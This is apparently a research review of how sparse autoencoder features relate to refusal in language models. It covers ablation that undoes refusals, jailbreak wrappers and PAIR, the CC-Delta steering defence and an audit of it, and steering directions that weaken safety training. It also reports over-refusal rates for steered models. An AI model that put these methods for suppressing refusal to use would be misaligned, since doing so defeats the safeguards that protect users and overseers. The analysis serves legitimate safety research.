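In a later test, altering random features undid 5% of refusals. At that rate, 99.4% of irrelevant features would pass. The rate for a single random feature may be lower, because that test altered several at once, but the share of features that pass is still poor evidence without a comparison to random features.

The effect sizes are more convincing. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating any one of the 47 features undid at least 20% of the refusals tested, which chance alone is unlikely to explain. A better criterion would be to ablate a few hundred random features of similar activity and count a candidate only if ablating it undoes more refusals than ablating 95% of the random features does.

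Some of the successes are doubtful for another reason. As a base model, Gemma-2-2B rarely refuses outright, and several published examples show little change in substance. When asked to create a botnet, it wrote news-like text about a ransomware group both with and without the feature. Qwen3-8B clearly refused before the ablation. Afterwards, in two of the three published examples, it continued the request in the first person, as if it were planning the crime. It no longer refused, but it also no longer answered the user as a chat assistant usually does, so the feature may do more than control refusal.

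### Whether specialised features matter most

Swain and Dutta also report that, among ten features they compared in Gemma-2-2B, the most specialised had the largest effects. Ablating a feature for requests to disclose confidential information undid 85% of refusals, and ablating one for short commands to do something harmful undid 82%. The broadest feature, which covers nearly every kind of harm, had the smallest effect at 49%. Their explanation is that several features can detect general harm, but no other feature detects the content a specialised one does.

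This seems to contradict Yeo and colleagues, who found that features shared across categories mattered most. Part of the conflict comes from different definitions of "specialised". A feature for short commands responds to a narrow kind of wording, but people can phrase a request about any crime as a command, so Yeo and colleagues could well count it as shared. Klerings and colleagues likewise found a command feature that affects refusal in Gemma 2 2B.

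Swain and Dutta calculate each percentage only over requests on which the feature is active, so it doesn't show the feature's share of all refusals. If a hypothetical specialist feature were active on 2% of refused requests, and ablating it undid 85% of those refusals, it would account for 1.7% of all refusals. A broad feature that was active on 60% of refused requests, with 49% of those refusals undone by ablation, would account for about 29% and so matter more overall, even though the specialist would matter more on its own subject.

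The specialisation finding is weak. It rests on ten features in a base model, and a language model judged how specialised each one was by reading replies from the ablation experiments, so the descriptions and the effect sizes come from the same data. One feature in the same model is also a clear counterexample. Swain and Dutta use it to illustrate broad activity, as it was active on 69% of refused prompts and 41% of benign ones, but it undid 81% of refusals in their main experiment, more than any other candidate.

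Yeo and colleagues' evidence is more relevant to chat models because they tested two of them and compared features within each category. However, they held the refusal features fixed, which would have hidden a large effect from a piracy feature, so their results don't rule one out. The two studies would be easier to compare if someone ablated a specialised feature in a chat model, left all other features free to respond, and reported what share of piracy refusals and what share of all refusals this undid.

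### Increasing inhibition and restoring features

Ablation sets a feature to zero, but a jailbreak can only change it through the prompt. In a test closer to their theory of jailbreaks, Swain and Dutta kept the prompt unchanged and strengthened the active features that inhibit a chosen feature. At the three strengths they tried, the chosen feature's activation fell by an average of 24%, 35% and 42%, while 9%, 18% and 29% of refusals turned into compliance. As a control, they strengthened an equal number of random active features in the same layers. At the highest strength, this lowered the chosen feature's activation by 6% and turned 5% of refusals into compliance.

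The steady rise and the random control make this better evidence of a causal effect than the count of validated features. The result shows that strengthening the inhibitors can undo refusals, but not that it does so by weakening the chosen feature. The inhibitors also write to the residual stream, where they can affect the reply in other ways. The random control matched the number of features but not their activation, so the edit to the inhibitors may have been larger. Strengthening the inhibitors while holding the chosen feature at its original activation would help to test whether that feature is responsible. If the model still complied as often, the inhibitors must be undoing refusals in some other way.

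The reverse experiment, restoring a feature to bring back refusal, mostly failed. Swain and Dutta took 182 requests that Gemma-2-2B had refused but answered once they were rewritten. For each rewrite, they set one feature back to its activation on the original request, and refusal returned in only 27 cases (14.8%). Weakening the inhibitors on a successful attack didn't reliably bring it back either. They conclude that refusal depends on several features together, so removing one can be enough to end it, but restoring one doesn't undo the attack's other changes. If so, a model that needs its piracy feature to refuse may still comply when that feature is fully active.

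Even the 27 reversals may include some chance results. Three of the ten features had an average activation of zero on the original requests. If the researchers used these averages, "restoring" such a feature meant setting it to zero, the same as ablating it. Ablating one of the three had undone 71% of refusals, yet refusal returned on 20% of the attacks when it was "restored". Restoring random features on the same attacks would show how often refusal returns by chance.

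## Testing a feature by steering

Steering tests whether more of a feature is enough to make a model refuse, while ablation tests whether the model needs the feature in order to refuse. A researcher raises the feature's activation, or adds its direction to the residual stream, and counts how many replies change. If raising a piracy feature makes a model refuse requests that it otherwise answers, the feature's direction can cause refusals. But the feature may never activate that strongly without steering, and adding directions unrelated to piracy can also change how often the model refuses.

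### Clamping and additive steering

Clamping sets a feature to a fixed value $c$, whatever its activation was. If the researcher keeps the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, the edited activation is

$$x' = x + \big(c - f_i(x)\big)\,d_i$$

Ablation is the special case where $c$ is zero. Additive steering instead adds the same amount of the feature's direction everywhere:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,d_i$$

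The two can have opposite effects, depending on how active the feature already was:

| Feature's own activation | Change when clamped to 5 | Change with $\alpha = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5 | +3 |
| 2 | +3 | +3 |
| 8 | −3 | +3 |

Clamping a piracy feature to 5 would therefore weaken it on the most obvious piracy requests and strengthen it on text about gardening. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) uses additive steering to avoid such reversals. This method doesn't use the encoder, so the result depends on the direction the feature writes, not on what activates it.

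Steering one feature usually changes others too. Duan steered with 300 features in each of four models and measured how consistent each feature's effect was across texts and how many later features it disturbed. Statistics computed before steering partly predicted both, but the best predictor differed between models. A feature that disturbs many others might change refusals for that reason alone, so a researcher should compare a piracy feature with control features likely to cause similar side effects.

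### Features that detect a topic and features that change the output

A feature can detect a topic well but be nearly useless for steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which respond to particular words in the text, from output features, which make particular words more likely in the reply.

For each feature, they list the 20 tokens that its direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they steer strongly with the feature on a neutral opening phrase and find the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions. If that token has rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens and probability $p$, the output score is the increase that steering causes in

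$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

This quantity is usually close to zero without steering. If steering makes a listed token the most likely one, with a probability of 0.8, the output score is about 0.8.

In Gemma 2 2B, a layer-8 feature for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Strong steering with this feature made the model repeat the word "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer-22 feature for hair had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

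Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores, and those in the last third tended to have high output scores. Few features scored highly on both. Features in the middle layers, where researchers often steer, generally had low scores on both.

Discarding features with low output scores roughly doubled how often the steered text contained the target words. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, the best filtered scores for Gemma 2 9B were about three times the scores originally published for SAEs. Filtering accounts for only part of this gain, because Arad and colleagues' unfiltered runs also beat the published scores. Filtering raised their score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Prompting the model to use the concept scored about 1.07.

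Counting refusals directly is a better test of whether a piracy feature causes them than the feature's output score. A high score would mean that steering makes the model write words such as "pirated", which is not a refusal. A low score is not a reason to discard the feature, because it might work by activating later refusal features without promoting any particular words. The scam feature that Lee, Breck and Arditi added in an early layer of Gemma may work this way.

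### Strengthening a refusal feature

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Microsoft's small chat model Phi-3 Mini safer by clamping a refusal feature to a high value. They recorded which features were active while the model refused one openly harmful request and found fewer than 100 candidates. They then clamped each candidate on 250 test prompts and chose the one that most consistently increased refusals of unsafe prompts. Because they found the feature in the text of a refusal, their results are evidence about refusal features, not about features for piracy or drugs.

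They also steered Llama 3.1 8B with a refusal feature. WildGuard, one of their test sets, includes both disguised harmful requests and harmless prompts.

| Measure | Phi-3 Mini, unsteered | Phi-3 Mini, weaker steering | Phi-3 Mini, stronger steering | Llama, unsteered | Llama, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 59.8% | 80.0% |
| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 3.1% | 11.9% |
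| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% | 8.0% | 60.7% |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% | 59.1% |
| Accuracy on school maths | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 78.9% | 60.7% |

(Steered Llama's figures for XSTest and school maths are identical to two decimal places, so one of them may be a misprint.)

Steering made Phi-3 Mini refuse more prompts, both safe and unsafe, but didn't make it better at telling them apart. On WildGuard, the gap between the refusal rates for unsafe and safe prompts was 52 percentage points without steering, 50 with weaker steering and 28 with stronger steering. Llama's results were better, with the gap growing from 57 points to 68.

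Steering also reduced the average success rate of an attack that builds up to a harmful request over several turns, from 56% to 43% with weaker steering and 33% with stronger steering. A system prompt about safety reduced the rate to 29% with almost no loss of accuracy, although the model then refused 55% of the safe XSTest prompts.

The loss of accuracy is probably a general effect of such strong steering, not of the refusal feature in particular. As a control, O'Brien and colleagues steered Phi-3 Mini with a feature for Western philosophy, which could lower accuracy even more than the refusal feature did. It also produced the false statement that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Over-refusal doesn't explain the loss, because they found no refusals in the model's benchmark answers. Accuracy fell even in harmless subjects such as maths, and on the multiple-choice knowledge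 test the steered model answered C much more often than any other option.

Gentler steering worked better against adversarial suffixes. When O'Brien and colleagues clamped two features to lower values, the attack's success rate on Phi-3 Mini fell from 54% to 13%. Accuracy fell by only three points on general knowledge and rose by two on school maths. But they had optimised the suffixes against the unsteered model, so an attacker who optimised new ones against the steered model might succeed more often.

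### How CC-Delta selects and steers features

CC-Delta, a defence by Assogba and colleagues, starts from the changes that wrapper attacks make to a model's features. The researchers first put each of 404 harmful requests inside five different wrappers, then paired each wrapped request with its plain version, which gave 2,020 pairs.

The second step matches the tokens. In both prompts of pair $j$, the method averages the activation of feature $i$ over the words of the request only, then takes the difference:

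$$D_{ij} = \bar f_{ij}^{\,\text{plain}} - \bar f_{ij}^{\,\text{wrapped}}$$

A positive difference means that the feature was weaker inside the wrapper.

The third step tests for consistent differences. It first discards features that change in more than 95% of pairs, because such changes probably reflect the style of the templates. It then applies the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which drops differences of zero, ranks the rest by size and compares the rank totals of the positive and negative differences. Suppose the differences in five pairs are 4, 3, 2, −1 and 0. The positive differences have ranks 4, 3 and 2, which total 9, and the negative one has rank 1. If positive and negative differences were equally likely, the positive total would be at least 9 one time in eight, so this result is only weak evidence of a consistent difference. With 2,020 pairs, the test can detect quite small shifts.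 The method also corrects for the number of features that would pass by chance, because it tests tens of thousands of them. It ranks the features that pass by the size of their median difference divided by the spread.

The last step is the mean shift. For the set $S$ of top-ranked features, the method computes each feature's average difference, $\Delta_i$, and adds it back while the model runs:

$$x' = x + \alpha \sum_{i \in S} \Delta_i\, d_i$$

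The sum is the same for every prompt and token, so CC-Delta amounts to additive steering with one fixed vector. The SAE is needed only to choose that vector.

### Results on thirteen attacks

Assogba and colleagues tested CC-Delta on six wrapper attacks, six rewriting attacks and PAIR. They used only five of these attacks, all wrappers, to choose the features. The safety score is one minus the average harmfulness of the replies, as rated by two automated judges. The table gives the best scores among settings that lowered none of three utility measures (knowledge, instruction following and fluency) by more than ten points. Dense steering is a similar method that uses raw activations instead of SAE features.

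| Model | 12 attacks, no defence | 12 attacks, CC-Delta | 12 attacks, dense steering | PAIR, no defence | PAIR, CC-Delta | PAIR, dense steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.539 | 0.633 | 0.604 | 0.220 | 0.296 | 0.244 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.562 | 0.705 | 0.701 | 0.194 | 0.252 | 0.218 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.675 | 0.741 | 0.674 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.183 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.533 | 0.704 | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.364 | 0.211 |

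CC-Delta did better than dense steering in every comparison. The improvements were useful but moderate, and only slight on the 12 attacks in Gemma 2 9B. On Llama, adding a reminder to answer responsibly raised the score on the 12 attacks to 0.773, more than CC-Delta did, with almost no loss of utility.

Stronger steering raised CC-Delta's safety score to about 0.99 on all four models, but fluency fell to between 0 and 0.2, compared with about 1 without steering. Much of that safety score may therefore come from incoherent replies rather than refusals.

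Because the features also worked against PAIR and the other new attacks, Assogba and colleagues concluded that the features relate to how jailbreaks work and not to surface formatting. The feature labels offer little support for this. The top 25 features for Llama have labels about free speech law, musicians, healthy drinks and Java code, and none mentions a crime. All 25 were weaker inside the wrappers, and 19 were inactive there. Those 19 also had almost the same average activation on the plain requests, between 10.7 and 11.1. Features for 19 separate subjects are unlikely to match so closely, which suggests that something other than the subject was activating them.

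### An audit of the selected features

An August 2026 audit by Lin and colleagues offers a likely explanation. They repeated CC-Delta's selection, which produced the 25 features mentioned earlier, and 21 of these are active almost only at the first token. The matching step compares only the words of the request, so when a wrapper moves those words away from the first position, the method records a large drop in their activation. A harmless wrapper would presumably cause the same drop.

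The audit uses a measure called feature nonlocality, which describes how widely the tokens that influence a feature are spread over the preceding text. For a feature with activation $z$ at some token, the influence of the token at position $t$ is the squared size of the gradient of $z$ with respect to that token's input vector $x_t$. Dividing each influence by the total gives shares $p(t)$ that add up to one, and nonlocality is the entropy of these shares:

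$$J(t) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_t} \right\rVert^2, \qquad p(t) = \frac{J(t)}{\sum_{s} J(s)}, \qquad H = -\sum_t p(t)\,\log_2 p(t)$$

If one token has all the influence, $H$ is 0 bits. If three tokens have shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, $H$ is 1.5 bits. The maximum for 128 tokens is 7 bits, reached when all have equal influence. Lin and colleagues usually average $H$ over a feature's 32 strongest activations. In Gemma 2 2B, a feature for the name Robert scored about 1 bit, and one for expressions of uncertainty scored about 5 bits.

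Nonlocality is only a rough guide to how abstract a feature is. Among the reasoning features tested, it correlated moderately with resistance to injected trigger words (0.39 to 0.46) and weakly with robustness to paraphrasing (0.27). For the 21 positional features, it adds little to knowing where they are active, because a feature active at the first position has no earlier text to draw on and so has zero nonlocality by definition. Recording the token on which each feature was active would have revealed the same problem without calculating gradients.

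In the more important part of the audit, Lin and colleagues split the 25 features into the 21 positional ones and the four that respond to content, then steered with each group separately. They used 404 harmful requests, both in plain form and inside the wrapper that CC-Delta had not used for selection. Each score is the share of requests on which the model gave no harmful help.

| Steering | Inside the held-out wrapper | Plain requests |
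|---|---|---|
| None | 0.511 | 0.963 |
| All 25 features | 0.887 | 0.963 |
| 21 positional features | 0.911 | 0.915 |
| 4 content features | 0.504 | 0.954 |
| Random direction, as long as the positional vector | 0.630 | 0.943 |
| Random direction, as long as the vector for all 25 | 0.775 | 0.966 |

The positional features account for the whole improvement, while the content features had no visible effect. The content vector was about 18% longer than the positional one, so weaker steering doesn't explain this result. With 404 requests, the difference between 0.911 and 0.887 could be due to chance. The positional features also made the model slightly less safe on plain requests.

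Steering with all 25 features raised the safety score by 0.376. A random direction of the same length raised it by 0.264, or 70% as much, so most of the full set's benefit could come from disturbing the model with a vector of that size. The positional features did much better than their own random control, so their direction has a specific effect, but that effect has no clear connection to recognising harm.

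This is possible because what activates a feature is separate from what adding its direction does. CC-Delta adds the positional features' directions at almost every token, even where the features would normally be inactive. This might make the model treat the wrapped request as if it were at the start of the prompt, where the model would normally refuse it, but Lin and colleagues leave the mechanism open. The defence's success is evidence about the effect of adding these directions, but it is not evidence that the model normally uses the features to detect harm or that jailbreaks succeed by suppressing them.

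The audit covers one model and one held-out attack. Lin and colleagues say they used the same model as the original study, but the one they name, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, isn't among the four that Assogba and colleagues tested. Lin and colleagues also did not repeat the split for rewriting attacks or PAIR, where a first-position effect is a less obvious explanation for CC-Delta's success. The nearly equal activations in the original Llama results suggest that the same problem occurred there, but confirming it would require recording the positions in that model.

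### Unrelated directions can also weaken refusal

In the audit, steering with random directions made a model safer under attack. Other studies have found that directions not intended to affect refusal can make models less safe. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) cites *Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov and colleagues, 2025) as showing that steering can break a model's safety training even with random directions or directions taken from SAE features.

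Xiong and colleagues studied steering that a developer might use to make a model more useful. Using only harmless examples, they built one direction that makes a model more compliant and another that makes it answer in JSON, a common data format. Steering made the three chat models they tested easier to jailbreak, and in some cases an automated attack succeeded nearly 99% of the time. The compliance direction is by design the opposite of a refusal direction, so its effect is unsurprising. The JSON direction is a better test of whether unrelated steering weakens refusal, but the highest success rates may not have come from it.

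Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested a wider range of directions in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The directions represented traits such as sycophancy, openness and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. Depending on the trait and model, steering raised the success rate of simple attacks by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Without an attack, steering usually changed the success rate of harmful requests by less than 15 points. In an extreme case, steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards self-awareness raised that rate from 4% to 42%.

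A trait's name was a poor guide to its effect, but its direction's overlap with the refusal direction was a good one. In five of the six models, the correlation between this overlap and the change in attack success was between −0.92 and −0.95. Directions that pointed towards refusal made attacks fail more often, and those that pointed away made them succeed. There was no clear relationship in the smallest model. Li and colleagues also removed the overlapping part of each vector $v$, where $\hat r$ is the refusal direction scaled to length one:

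$$v' = v - (v \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$$

This consistently reduced the effect on attack success, so the overlap seems to be part of the cause. The study didn't test random directions or SAE features, but the same explanation could apply to them. A feature for any subject might change refusals because its direction happens to overlap with the refusal direction.

Whether a disturbance weakens or strengthens refusal may also depend on the prompts. Chat models usually refuse plain harmful requests, so a disturbance can weaken refusal there more than it can strengthen it. An attack that works about half the time may depend on easily disrupted details of the prompt's effect on the model, so a disturbance could make it fail more often. This would explain why random steering can look like a jailbreak in one study and a defence in another. It is also a reason to test control directions on the same prompts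 as the piracy feature.

### Controls for a piracy feature

If steering with a piracy feature makes a model refuse disguised requests for pirated films more often, the following comparisons would help show whether the feature's subject contributed to the increase in refusals.

| Comparison | What a similar effect would suggest |
|---|---|
| Random directions of the same length | Any disturbance of this size changes refusals |
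| Features for harmless subjects, matched for length and side effects | The feature's subject doesn't matter |
| Disguised requests about fraud or drugs | The direction promotes refusal in general |
| Harmless questions about piracy | Steering causes over-refusal |

For example, suppose the piracy feature raises the refusal rate from 50% to 80%, while random directions of the same length raise it to 70% on average. Only 10 of the 30 points are specific to the piracy feature. One random direction is not enough, because some overlap with the refusal direction by chance. With 39 random directions, a piracy feature that was no different from them would have the largest effect only one time in 40.

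If the feature also raises refusals of disguised fraud requests from 50% to 78%, it is acting mostly as a refusal feature. A true piracy feature should have a clearly larger effect on piracy requests than on other harmful ones. Even if the feature tracks intent, steering might make the model refuse harmless piracy questions, because steering artificially adds the signal that the request is harmful. Those refusals would be a drawback of using the feature as a defence, but they wouldn't show what normally activates it.

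The researcher should repeat the test after removing the feature's overlap with the refusal direction. If the effect remains, the feature may be acting through later features. If the effect disappears, the feature was writing directly to the refusal direction. That could be its normal role, or the two directions could overlap by chance. Ablating the feature on ordinary piracy requests, with the controls for ablation, would help to distinguish these explanations.

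To show how the model normally behaves, steering should also raise the feature no higher than it gets on piracy requests. At five times that level, a model may refuse for reasons that never arise in use. A good test would take successful attacks on which the piracy feature is weak and raise it only to its level on the plain versions of the same requests, which the model refuses. When Swain and Dutta did this with other features, refusal returned in only 15% of cases. The researcher should also count incoherent replies separately from refusals and check accuracy on unrelated tasks, since the safety scores for CC-Delta and the benchmark results for Phi-3 Mini show how much damage strong steering can do.

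Steering can't replace the earlier checks on what activates the feature. If the feature activates on words about piracy wherever they appear, and steering with it specifically affects piracy requests, it is reasonable to claim that a piracy feature can cause refusals. If it activates only at the first position, the steering result may still be useful for building a defence, but the feature should not be called a piracy feature.
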